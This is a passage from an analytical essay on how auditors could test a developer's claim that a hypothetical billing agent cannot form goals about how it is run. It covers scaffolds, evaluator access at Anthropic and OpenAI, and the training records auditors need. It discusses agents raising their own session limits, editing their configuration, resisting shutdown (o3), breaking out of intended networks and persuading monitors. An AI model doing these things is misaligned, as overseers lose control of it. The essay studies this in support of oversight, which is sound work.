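Elaborate software does not always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's general scaffolds with two that Anthropic and OpenAI optimised for their models. Neither company's scaffold significantly changed the length of task that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 could complete. But *AgencyBench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better with Anthropic's software than with a general scaffold, though on only ten scenarios.

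These results are compatible if METR's scaffolds already supplied most of what its tasks required. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed leaderboard results for 18 models, warn that any measured gain depends on the baseline. In their data, scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than models did, but some models performed worse after switching scaffolds. Gains are likely to be large when the old software lacked something the task needed. This is a reason to expect large gains for the billing agent, which starts with only two tools and no memory between sessions.

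None of these experiments measured situational awareness directly, but METR noticed that GPT-5, running in Codex, often ended an automated test by offering more help to a user who did not exist. Codex is mostly for interactive work, so it may have encouraged the mistake. If so, a scaffold can worsen a system's understanding of its own situation as well as improve it.

### Four changes to the billing agent

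Suppose the invented agent starts with three gaps. It doesn't apply facts about AI systems to itself unless someone points out the connection. It carries nothing from one session to the next. It doesn't predict that anything it can do would change how it is run. Any one of these gaps is enough to make Premise 2 true, because the premise says only that the system lacks at least one necessary capability. An engineer now tries four changes, each on a fresh copy of the original agent.

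In the first copy, the engineer adds a memory file. The agent writes a summary after each session, and the software inserts recent summaries into the next session. A customer mentions that the company will replace the agent in March, the agent records this, and later sessions begin with that fact. The agent now has persistence between sessions, and a note reading "the company will replace this agent" also supplies self-location. Premise 1 still holds, but premise 2 holds only because the agent doesn't connect any of its actions with the replacement. If another customer mentions that complaints could delay the replacement, and the agent records that too, premise 2 may fail.

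A badly designed memory can hide this problem from an auditor. In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) gave agents puzzles that returned after a gap and let them store what they had learned. The model GLM-5.3 Flash wrote down a rule for every puzzle, but the software showed it only six notes at a time and selected them without information about which puzzle was next. The right rule reached the model on only 40 of 154 returns. An auditor who tested the billing agent with a memory like this would learn little about what the agent could do with a better one.

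The engineer adds a web browser to the second copy. The agent can now read the company's announcement of a new support system, the manual for its own software, and the writing about AI that the filter removed. If a session limit blocks a refund, it can search for the error message, find out what the limit applies to, and ask the customer to request a higher one. The browser supplies self-location and causal prediction, and the agent already had persistence within a session. Premise 1 still holds, but premise 2 may now fail for any goal that fits into one session.

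Premise 2 still holds for goals that must last longer, provided the browser can only read pages. If the browser can also submit forms, the agent could leave itself a note on a public web page and find it the next day.

The developer's narrower claim allows for facts that a tool supplies, so the browser doesn't make it false. But the browser does make the claim nearly useless, because it could supply those facts in any session.

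In the third copy, the agent can read and edit its own configuration file. The file is headed "billing-7, customer support agent" and includes a line limiting refunds to 20 per session. That line gives the agent most of what it had to work out for itself in the session-limit test. Sifakis divides an agent's environment into the World outside it and the Self, which is its own hardware, software and knowledge. The original agent's tools acted only on customers' accounts, but this copy can act on the Self. Premise 1 still holds, but if the model can use what it reads, Premise 2 fails for workload and any other condition with a setting in the file. Premise 2 may still hold for retraining, which another team carries out on other machines.

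If the file also has a setting for memory, the agent could give itself the persistence it lacked. With wider permissions, it could rewrite the software around it. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, told models to write complete scaffolds for themselves and tested the scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3 games not used in development. Scores ranged from zero to nearly perfect. GPT-6 Astra's scaffolds scored between 92.6 and 97.6 out of 100. Those by Claude Opus 5 averaged about 40, although a scaffold developed under human direction had reached 100 with the same model. Two rounds of revision raised the average across all models by only 2.8 points, which could be chance. Some models can therefore build themselves useful memory and planning software when told to, but they do not yet improve it reliably.

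In the fourth copy, a second agent, built on a stronger general-purpose model, assigns the billing agent its tasks and checks the results. If the second agent tells the billing agent to keep the process "billing-7" running, and the billing agent has a tool for restarting it, premise 1 fails, as it does whenever someone else supplies the goal. Premise 2 may still be true of the billing agent alone, because it may be unable to apply any of this to itself. But premise 2 is probably false of the two agents together, because the second agent may have all three capabilities. The developer could still say that the billing model does not originate such goals, but that would do little to reassure a company running both agents.

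*Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports results for a similar arrangement, in which a general model that handles images and text supervised an unchanged robot controller. Averaged over three supervising models, success rose from 3.3% to 34.4% on tasks that require memory and from 16.9% to 23.5% on long tasks. A test of the controller alone would have missed most of the combined system's ability on memory tasks.

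A developer's claim that its agent has none of these additions also needs to be verified, because in 2026 AI agents reached networks that their developers had meant to keep them off. Lenton and colleagues report a similar problem with a puzzle benchmark, where one of their agent programs reached the evaluation itself in an early run. The billing agent's auditor could put a file on an outside server and test whether the agent can fetch it.

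### Testing the systems that customers will build

In its April 2026 safety framework, Google DeepMind says it seeks to test models with appropriate scaffolding, computing power and other additions, to assess "systems that will likely be produced with the model" as well as the model itself. This is sensible, and it addresses part of the outside reviewers' complaint that Google's 2025 safety case left the boundary of the system undefined.

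The policy depends on Google's forecast of what people will build. That may be reasonable for a general-purpose model, but the billing developer's claim covers every combination of the tools on its list, including unlikely ones. Google also decides whether a later version of a model needs a new assessment by looking for new capabilities in it. A customer who connects an unchanged model to a memory file has not created a new version. Google's monitoring after release might detect the resulting change in behaviour, but only once the system is in use.

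The billing agent's auditor cannot test everything either. If the developer lists ten additions, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Testing each addition separately would miss cases in which the browser finds a fact and the memory file preserves it. Testing all ten at once would catch more of these cases, but an agent that failed with all ten might still succeed with fewer, because extra software can confuse a weak model.

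### Models too weak to use their tools

Lenton and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, on 100 unfamiliar puzzles. It solved 31 in a simple loop without coding tools, but only 18 in a full agent program with tools. Stored notes did not help it much with puzzles it had met before, even when the stronger GLM model wrote the notes.

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) describes a programming task on which models did worse with a scaffold that limited them to ten steps than with no scaffold. One model needed a limit of 75 steps to match its result without the scaffold. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2023 that many enhancements work only in sufficiently large models.

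These results support a different defence of the inability claim. A developer could argue that its model is too weak for any browser or memory file to help it form goals about how it is run. This is probably true of some small models, but a developer who relies on this argument has to show that the weakness is in the model and not in the software.

Lehmann and Vahdati show how to tell whether the model or the scaffold is limiting performance by swapping them. They gave scaffolds written by GPT-5.6 Sol to Terra and Luna, two models with very low scores. Neither improved, so the limit was the models' own play. When Sol played with scaffolds written by a Claude Sonnet model, the scores stayed near the bottom, so the problem was those scaffolds.

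The billing agent's auditor could build a scaffold and run the session-limit test in it, first with a strong model and then with the billing agent's model. If only the billing agent's model fails, the cause is probably in its weights. If both fail, the auditor has learned only that the scaffold is poor.

A floor found this way can change. When both Qwen and GLM received written advice on saving and reusing solutions, GLM's notes reduced Qwen's penalty for mistakes and requests for examples by about a third on puzzles it had seen before. When Lenton and colleagues instead trained Qwen to imitate GLM inside the agent program, it solved 47 to 52 of the 100 unfamiliar puzzles. Part of what it learned was how to use the program. The billing developer's claim covers both fine-tuning and added tools, so the auditor should train the model to use the scaffold before looking for the floor.

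The auditor could also run the same scaffold with several sizes of model from one family to find the size at which the system starts to succeed. The results might not change steadily with size. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, the middle of the three Claude models depended least on its scaffold when faulty runs were counted as failures. An auditor should therefore be careful about judging one model by the results of larger or smaller models in the same family.

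The billing agent is a poor candidate for this defence because it already handles multi-step tasks. If it passes the matched payment task, it may lack only the knowledge that the session limit applies to it, which a memory file, a browser or a configuration file could easily supply.

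## What access auditors need and what they are given

An auditor needs more than the customers' chat window to fine-tune the billing agent on 10,000 examples or to run its model in a different scaffold. The auditor also needs the training data to check the filter. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Those evaluators mostly look for misbehaviour and weak safeguards, and only part of their access would help to confirm that a capability is missing.

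### Five kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes five kinds of access. The right-hand column below shows how each applies to the billing developer's claim.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Part of the claim it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Enter inputs and examine the outputs | Whether the agent shows the capability under the prompts the auditor tries |
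| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as activations | Whether the agent represents its session limit even when it does nothing about it |
| De facto white-box | Run any process on the model, including fine-tuning, without being able to copy the weights | Whether the limit survives fine-tuning |
| White-box | Use the weights without restriction | The same, on the auditor's own computers |
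| Outside-the-box | See training data, code, documentation, deployment details and internal test results | Whether the filter ran as described, and whether customers use the system that the auditor tested |

Checking the billing developer's claim requires both fine-tuning and outside-the-box access. An auditor can't tell from the weights alone which documents the developer removed before training, and even with the whole training set, needs the model to find out whether the agent worked out the missing facts by itself.

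The developer can let an auditor fine-tune the model without handing over the weights. If it already sells fine-tuning to customers, the auditor could use the same service, provided that the service accepts examples on any subject. A service that rejected examples about shutting down AI systems would leave part of the claim untested.

Casper and colleagues add that black-box access prevents an auditor from studying the parts of a system separately. Suppose the billing developer has added a filter that blocks any reply the model writes about replacement. An auditor outside the system would see no such replies, and would have to run the model without the filter to learn whether it produces any.

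### Why queries cannot separate suppressed from absent

Suppose an auditor begins with a 20% probability that the billing agent has the capability and good prompts will bring it out, a 30% probability that the capability is suppressed so deeply that no available prompt will bring it out, and a 50% probability that it is absent. The agent then fails on every prompt, which rules out the first possibility. Failure was certain under either of the other two, so their ratio stays at three to five. The probability that the capability is suppressed rises from 30% to 37.5%, and further failed prompts would not change it.

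Fine-tuning can change the probability that a capability is suppressed rather than absent, because the two cases lead to different results. Suppose a short run on ordinary billing conversations would expose a suppressed capability 80% of the time and never teach an absent one. If the agent still fails after that run, the probability that the capability is suppressed falls from 37.5% to about 11%. In experiments by Che and colleagues, tampering restored knowledge that prompts had failed to bring out, which suggests that this difference is large in practice.

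Casper and colleagues found that, as far as the public knew in January 2024, outside audits of leading proprietary systems had relied on black-box access and a little documentation. They concluded that auditors should always publish what access they had, because the same verdict can rest on very different evidence. For the billing agent, "we found no such goals" would be much stronger evidence from an auditor who had fine-tuned the model than from one who had only chatted with it.

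### AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, researchers proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most advanced general models. Readers can have more confidence in the findings of an audit at a higher level. The researchers recommended the first level, AAL-1, as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They also called for work to make the higher levels technically feasible.

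The scale fits the billing agent imperfectly because it covers a whole company's safety and security practices, including its internal use of models. An auditor could still borrow the idea of stating a level of confidence. A modest finding, such as "the agent failed these tests in this configuration", would need only a low level. The full claim probably needs one of the higher levels because it covers any prompt and a large amount of fine-tuning. It also depends on training records that the developer created and controls, so the auditor would have to rule out deception as well as error.

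### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a removal as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Anthropic makes the final decision on whether information falls into those categories, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

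The METR team cannot see customer data or legally privileged information, and it generally cannot see the architecture of Anthropic's models (how their internal parts are arranged). Anthropic can approve exceptions, but it argues that architecture is risky to leak and seldom relevant to a risk assessment. This argument is reasonable for a limit based on filtered training data, but it would fail for one based on removable weights, because an auditor has to know which weights the developer reserved and what else connects to them.

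The exclusion of customer data could matter more. An auditor of the billing agent would want recorded sessions to build realistic tests, and a list of the tools and memory stores customers had attached. The developer could supply both, with names and account numbers removed from the sessions.

METR published a review on 20 October that shows what internal documents can add. Its reviewers worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact the review, though Anthropic did neither. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. METR agreed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training, according to 春夏冬. That is an inability argument, and METR criticised a test used to support it. The test was meant to measure whether a model could evade Anthropic's internal monitoring,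 but it left out methods such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate.

METR also read examples of worrying behaviour that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led METR to judge two routes to sabotaging safety research riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. An auditor who sees only what a developer publishes could similarly underestimate the risk from the billing agent, for instance by never learning that it had once raised its own limit in an internal test.

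Even when auditors have good access, readers may not be able to check their findings. METR spent about eleven weeks studying how fast Anthropic's models were improving, with access to data on unreleased models and interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the published report, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He said this project was separate from the arrangement for the six embedded evaluators, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

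Anthropic's other main evaluator is the consulting company Accenture. Its AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes attacking models to expose flaws, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. When Anthropic announced the partnership in September, it promised access "comparable to an employee's" but said it was still working out the details, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. A month later, Anthropic said all its evaluator partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

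SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators, whose members investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Even so, for an earlier review it received an unredacted risk report and 110 pages of additional material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 of its questions. An auditor with this access could examine the billing developer's argument closely, but could not test whether the model's limit survives training.

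### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, their access depends on what each assessment needs and can include source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with staff and model checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training).

Apollo has the broadest assignment of the four. A team of six will spend four months assessing whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions. It will examine four claims: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The second is the closest to a claim of inability, but a model that could subvert and did not would also satisfy it, so Apollo would need a different test to show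 inability.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

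Suppose an engineer tells the billing agent's auditor that the filter crashed and let a batch of unfiltered documents into the training data. Under Apollo's terms, the auditor could publish this after finding the crash in the logs, or if the developer confirmed it. If the logs were missing and the developer refused to confirm it, the auditor could report the refusal but not the crash. The rule keeps an employee's mistaken remark from being published as a finding. But it also makes direct access to the records necessary, because a conversation may only show the auditor where to look.

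The other assignments are narrower:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on further agreement.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
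- Goodfire will analyse the internals of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of that pledge, because they are short pilots and assessors can't see the company's internal messages and can talk only to certain people. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also consider the agreements a retreat from the pledge. Their dismissals give them a reason to be critical, but most of the limits they object to appear in the agreements' terms.

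### Whether an auditor could test an inability claim

None of these arrangements is meant for testing a claim like the billing developer's. The table gives estimates of how far an auditor could test such a claim under each one.

| Arrangement | Fine-tune the model | See the training data | Test the deployed configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Probably, if its access really matches that of Anthropic's risk teams | Probably, apart from customer data | Anthropic's own safeguards, but not customers' data |
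| Accenture at Anthropic | Unclear while the details are unsettled | Unclear, though evaluators are to watch models in training | Yes for safeguards |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Possibly, as part of independent testing | Yes, where relevant to its four claims | Evidence from internal use |
| METR at OpenAI | Possibly, as part of its elicitation experiments | Records from one training run | No, because the first assessment concerns that run |
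| Transluce at OpenAI | Possibly, as part of independent testing | Mainly test results and related data | Selected public models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | No, because the work concerns training runs |

METR's agreement with OpenAI provides for sampling checkpoints, which means having them produce outputs. This is black-box access, even if the model is unreleased and the auditor works inside the company. If METR were also allowed to train the same checkpoint, it could find out whether a few hundred examples bring out an ability that sampling missed.

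Access to "relevant" training data may not be enough either. To verify the billing developer's filter, an auditor would need to search the data that passed through it for text it should have caught, and examine what it removed. If the developer chose which data the auditor saw, it could leave out the batch from the night of the crash.

### Who pays and who sets the questions

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September asking for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. They wrote that, at a minimum, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or pay them based on their findings. Under the company standard in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no equity in Anthropic and not depend on it financially or operationally.

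Accenture does not appear to meet the researchers' standard. In December 2025, it announced a joint business group with Anthropic, under which about 30,000 of its staff would be trained on Claude. Accenture could therefore lose valuable business if a harsh finding damaged the relationship or made its clients wary of Claude. Auditing OpenAI instead would not remove the conflict, because Accenture had announced a similar deal with OpenAI the week before, according to iTnews' *Accenture to train 30,000 staff on Anthropic's Claude*.

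Anthropic also pays for Accenture's evaluation work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic says the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments. A pooled fund would stop a developer from cutting off the auditor's fee after a bad result, but it would not help much if the developer could still choose the auditor.

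METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it acknowledges that AI companies give it access to models and tokens, the units companies use to measure usage. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has criticised Anthropic in public, which is some evidence against the charge. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on AI research in an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

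An auditor that takes no money from a company can still depend on its goodwill. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR writes that it needs strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the pilot and which redactions it contested. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary editorial caution, but contesting fewer redactions to preserve a relationship is a drawback of voluntary access.

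When a developer claims that a system cannot do something, who controls the audit's scope may matter more than who funds the auditor. A developer could hire an auditor with no financial ties to it and ask only whether the billing agent resists shutdown in ordinary use. The auditor would answer honestly that it doesn't, and the developer could quote that answer to support its claim of inability. The auditor should therefore have the right to choose its own tests within the claim's stated limits and to publish any request the developer refuses. In October, METR asked developers for private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about restrictions on access, which would make it easier for readers to recognise a narrow assignment.

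### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. A rival could use details of a model's training to catch up, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without safeguards. Some safety findings would help people who want to misuse a model. Conversations may contain private information that customers never agreed to share with an auditor. McCandlish added that publishing exactly what had sped up Anthropic's research would show others how to speed up theirs, which could increase the risks METR was worried about.

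These reasons support restricting copying and publication more strongly than they support withholding evidence from an auditor. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of protection: interfaces that let auditors run tests without copying the weights, secure rooms, and legal agreements like those in other industries. The billing agent's auditor could fine-tune the model on the developer's computers and leave with only the results.

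Auditors who work for competing companies also have to keep each client's secrets from the others. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes background checks, six levels of confidentiality, and training in which staff practise responding to sensitive questions. Only researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs. Anthropic's agreement similarly isolates the six embedded evaluators from the rest of METR. These precautions reduce the risk of a leak, but each additional person who knows a secret still adds some risk.

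Reuters has reported that the most difficult disputes concern information that is both valuable to competitors and necessary for assessing risk. The list of terms blocked by the billing developer's filter could be an example, since it may have taken months to develop and an auditor cannot judge the filter without it. The auditor could read the list in confidence and publish how much relevant text the filter missed, which would give readers some idea of the filter's quality without revealing how to copy it.

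### Legal duties

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, commits signatories to independent external evaluation of models that pose systemic risk. It allows exceptions, for example when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

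As introduced in 2025, California bills SB 813 and AB 1405 would have let the state designate independent organisations to certify AI systems and required AI auditors to enrol with the state, respectively. Enrolment would help the public identify auditors and report misconduct, but would not by itself give an auditor access to a model's weights.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is voluntary. OpenAI presents its four agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The billing developer has not signed the Accord, and its mid-sized model would probably fall outside the EU Code's provisions on systemic risk. The developer's auditor would therefore have only the access its contract grants, and would need to obtain the right to fine-tune the model before agreeing to assess the claim.

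## What the developer's records must show

The billing agent's auditor also has to decide which records to ask for, and the developer has to start keeping most of them before training begins. For each part of the claim, the auditor asks how it could be false even if every test came out clean, and requests the record that would reveal the problem. For example, the agent might fail the session-limit test only because the developer trained it to leave settings alone, so the auditor needs versions of the model from before that training.

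| Part of the claim | Record | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model did not learn how companies run AI systems | Origin of all training text; the filter's rules, logs and measured miss rate | How much relevant text the model read | What it learned from that text, and what it can work out by reasoning |
| The capability is absent, not suppressed | Checkpoints and training data from every stage | Whether an earlier version had the capability | Whether training removed it or only hid it |
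| Training did not build in long-running goals | Reward rules, task lengths and the runs that earned the most reward | Whether staying on or getting round limits paid off | Goals that training produced by accident |
| The agent does not work out the facts for itself | Instructions, tool descriptions and training conversations that tell it what it is | Which facts the developer supplied | Facts that customers and tools supply later |
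| The agent fails the tests | Logs of all runs, including failed and discarded ones | The results before anyone selected from them | Whether the tests could have found the capability |
| The failures reflect the agent, not the testers | Budget and methods of elicitation, and who did it | How hard skilled people tried | What better methods might bring out |
| The claim applies to the system in service | The full configuration, with each customer's additions | Whether the tests covered what customers use | Changes made after the audit |
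| Nothing in real use contradicts the claim | Incident reports and near misses, with complete transcripts | Counterexamples | Behaviour that nobody noticed |

### Training data and what the filter missed

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists the evidence an auditor would want at each phase of a system's life and suggests a check for each item. One check is to trace a worrying output back to its source in the training data. Suppose the billing agent writes in a test, without having been told, that companies replace low-rated support bots. If the auditor finds that statement in the training data, the filter missed a document. If the auditor finds nothing like it, the agent may have inferred it, and a better filter would not help.

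Suppose the billing developer filtered 500 million documents, of which 2 million were about how companies run AI systems, and the filter missed 1% of those 2 million. That would leave 20,000 relevant documents in the training data. At 1,000 tokens each, they would contain 20 million tokens, four times as many as a customer could add with 10,000 fine-tuning examples of 500 tokens each.

The developer has to estimate how many relevant documents the filter missed by labelling a random sample of the unfiltered data and checking which relevant documents got through. It can't count the misses directly, because the filter would have removed any it could recognise. A sample of 50,000 documents would contain about 200 relevant ones, of which the filter would have missed about two. With so few misses, the 95% interval for the miss rate is about 0.1% to 3.6%, or 2,400 to 71,000 missed documents. A sample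 of 500,000 would narrow the range to between 12,000 and 31,000.

Few developers would pay people to read half a million documents, so they would probably use a language model to do the labelling, and it makes mistakes too. Glarou and Jaggi had a model label 50,000 web documents as medical or not, taking the majority of five votes on each. They compared its labels with their own on 300 documents and got an F1 score of 0.89. F1 is 1 when a labeller finds every relevant document and flags no others. A labeller with that error rate can't reliably measure a miss rate of 1%. The errors may also overlap. If the filter and the labeller both fail to flag a relevant short story about a scrapped robot, nobody will count it as a miss. People should therefore check part of the sample, including documents that neither program flagged.

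The miss rate also depends heavily on how much other text the developer is willing to lose. Glarou and Jaggi's filter caught 99% of medical documents, but more than half of the documents it removed were not medical. At the threshold with the best F1 score, it would have left 15% of medical documents in the data. For the billing developer, a 15% miss rate would leave 300,000 documents in the data, compared with 20,000 at 1%. Text about AI may be harder to recognise than medical text because so much of it consists of passing remarks.

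The share of data that a filter removes cannot replace a miss rate. Tice and colleagues reported how much of their data the blocked terms flagged, but an auditor cannot determine from that figure alone how much text about AI remained.

The log should also contain the developer's definition of a relevant document. Glarou and Jaggi's definition of medicine left out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy, so an article on pregnancy that stayed in the data did not count as a miss. The billing developer would have to decide whether a manual on restarting computer processes is relevant.

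The auditor also needs to know how much of the training data was repeated. Tice and colleagues replaced the text they removed with repeats of what was left, so their filtered model was trained on 500 billion tokens, of which 453.5 billion were unique. If the billing developer repeated data in the same proportion, the 20,000 missed documents would appear about 22,000 times in total during training.

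Even with an exact count of the missed documents, the auditor would not know what the agent learned from them. The auditor could write one set of questions about facts that appear only in the missed documents, and another about facts that appear only in documents the filter removed. If the agent does clearly better on the first set, it learned something from the missed documents. A model that never saw either kind of document should take the same test, because some questions are easy to guess. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on one four-choice biology test.

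### Checkpoints from every training stage

A developer that documents only the longest stage of training can leave out the data that mattered most. Tice and colleagues added stories about well-behaved AI only in the last tenth of base training and got most of the improvement that came from adding them throughout. The billing developer should therefore record the data for each stage separately, including the example conversations that turned the model into an assistant.

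Checkpoints let an auditor test for a capability that later training may have hidden. Suppose the billing agent raises its own session limit in 12 of 100 trials at a checkpoint from just before the developer trained it to stay within its job, and the finished agent does so in none. The developer has probably suppressed the ability, and the auditor should expect a little fine-tuning to bring it back. If no checkpoint raises its own limit, even though the later ones all pass the matched payment task, the agent is more likely to lack the ability.

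Tests of a finished model can mislead an evaluator about how it was trained. Tice and colleagues trained one model on extra stories about misbehaving AI. Before assistant training, it made more misaligned choices than the ordinary model on one set of questions. After both models received identical assistant training, it made fewer. Someone who tested only the finished models would probably have guessed wrongly which one had been trained on the extra stories. The experiment measured propensity, but training could hide a capability in the same way.

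An early checkpoint may fail the session-limit test because it has not yet learned to call tools. The auditor could give every checkpoint the same brief training in tool use before testing it. Gaps between checkpoints are a more serious problem, since an ability could appear and vanish between two of them. The developer should save a checkpoint before and after every change to the training data or reward. If the billing model has 30 billion weights of two bytes each, a checkpoint takes up 60 gigabytes, and 200 of them would fit on a few hard disks.

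METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for a hypothetical developer, comes close to using checkpoints in this way. It suggests searching early and late checkpoints for worrying behaviour and disclosing behaviour that the developer trained away before release. It also calls for light testing after each phase of post-training and before the model gets new tools. But the records it would have the developer keep for ten years only describe the model, its integration into systems, its tests and its safeguards. They don't include the checkpoints, which an auditor would need to repeat the early tests.

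### Rewards for long-running goals

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour was rewarded. The reward records can therefore show whether training gave the agent a reason to keep itself running. Suppose the billing developer rewarded the agent only when it had finished all forty refunds in a batch, and some practice sessions stopped after twenty. An agent that got around the stop would have received more reward than one that accepted it. Palisade suspected that o3 resisted shutdown for a similar reason.

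The auditor should ask how long each kind of task lasted, what earned the reward, and whether a shutdown or a limit reduced the agent's reward. Tasks that run for days and are rewarded only at the end give an agent far more practice in pursuing a goal than tasks that end after one reply.

The developer should keep transcripts of the runs with the highest rewards as well as the written rules, because a model can earn reward in ways nobody intended. The auditor should search these transcripts for changes to settings, limits or the scoring program. METR also proposes that developers report whether they trained against a model's written reasoning. A developer that penalised every mention of shutdown in that reasoning may have taught the model to stop writing about shutdown without changing what guides its choices.

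### What the developer told the agent about itself

The narrower version of the billing developer's claim makes an exception for facts that someone supplies, so an auditor who finds the agent raising its own limit needs to know whether the exception applies. If the instructions say that the agent's sessions end after twenty refunds, the developer can reply that it supplied the fact. If neither the instructions nor anything else in the session mentions the limit, the agent has worked out the connection itself, and even the narrower claim is false.

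The developer should keep every version of the instructions and tool descriptions, and mark the training conversations in which the assistant describes itself. An auditor could then separate the conversations that only name the assistant ("I am an AI assistant") from those that describe its operating conditions ("I will not remember this after our chat ends").

### Every test run, and the effort behind it

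A developer can mislead an auditor without fabricating anything, by running several test campaigns and reporting only the most favorable one. Suppose a campaign misses the capability 30% of the time in an agent that has it. If the developer runs four independent campaigns on such an agent, there is a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) that at least one finds nothing. An auditor who initially thought there was a 30% chance that the agent had the capability, and who believed this was the only campaign, would lower that estimate to about 11%. If the auditor knew that the developer had picked the cleanest of four, the estimate should fall only to about 25%. With all four results, the auditor would not have to correct for selection, and a single campaign that found the capability would show that the agent has it.

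Testers have good reasons to discard a run in which the software crashed. But if an agent changes its own session limit, the session doesn't stop where it should, and an engineer could mistake this for a faulty test and delete the only counterexample. The testing software should therefore number each run at the start so that gaps are visible, and the records should include a written reason for each discarded run and the name of the person who gave it.

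The developer also has to document how hard it tried to bring the capability out. An auditor can learn little from a total of 500 hours without knowing how the testers spent them. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit with small neural networks as the auditors. They varied how much of the model's internal activity the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditing network was. More queries and a larger network helped most in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Access to internal activity was decisive in detecting whether a developer had swapped in the model's answer to a different question.

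None of these audits tested for a missing capability, and the first two used very small models. They still give an auditor a reason to ask how much effort went into each of prompts, scaffolds, fine-tuning and study of the model's internals. The record should also give the computing budget, the testers' experience with similar systems, and the results at each level of effort, so the auditor can see whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out.

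### The system in service and its incidents

The configuration record should identify the weights, instructions, tools, permissions, memory and scaffold, and anything each customer has added. It should also cover parts that the developer doesn't control. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) drew 43 requirements from 74 studies, then added one for outside components after two of the 128 practitioners surveyed pointed out that these were missing. Under that requirement, auditors would state how limited access to such components restricts their conclusion. For example, if the billing agent used another company's search service, the auditor could not say what the agent might read through that service next month.

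Incident reports matter more for a claim of inability than for most other claims, because a single incident can refute it. Legal definitions of a reportable incident are too narrow for this purpose. According to Goyal and colleagues, the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting. California's SB 53 covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines mainly by death, injury and catastrophic risk. A billing agent that raised its own session limit once would fall far below that threshold. The developer should therefore log any event in which the agent appears to act on how it is run, even if no harm follows.

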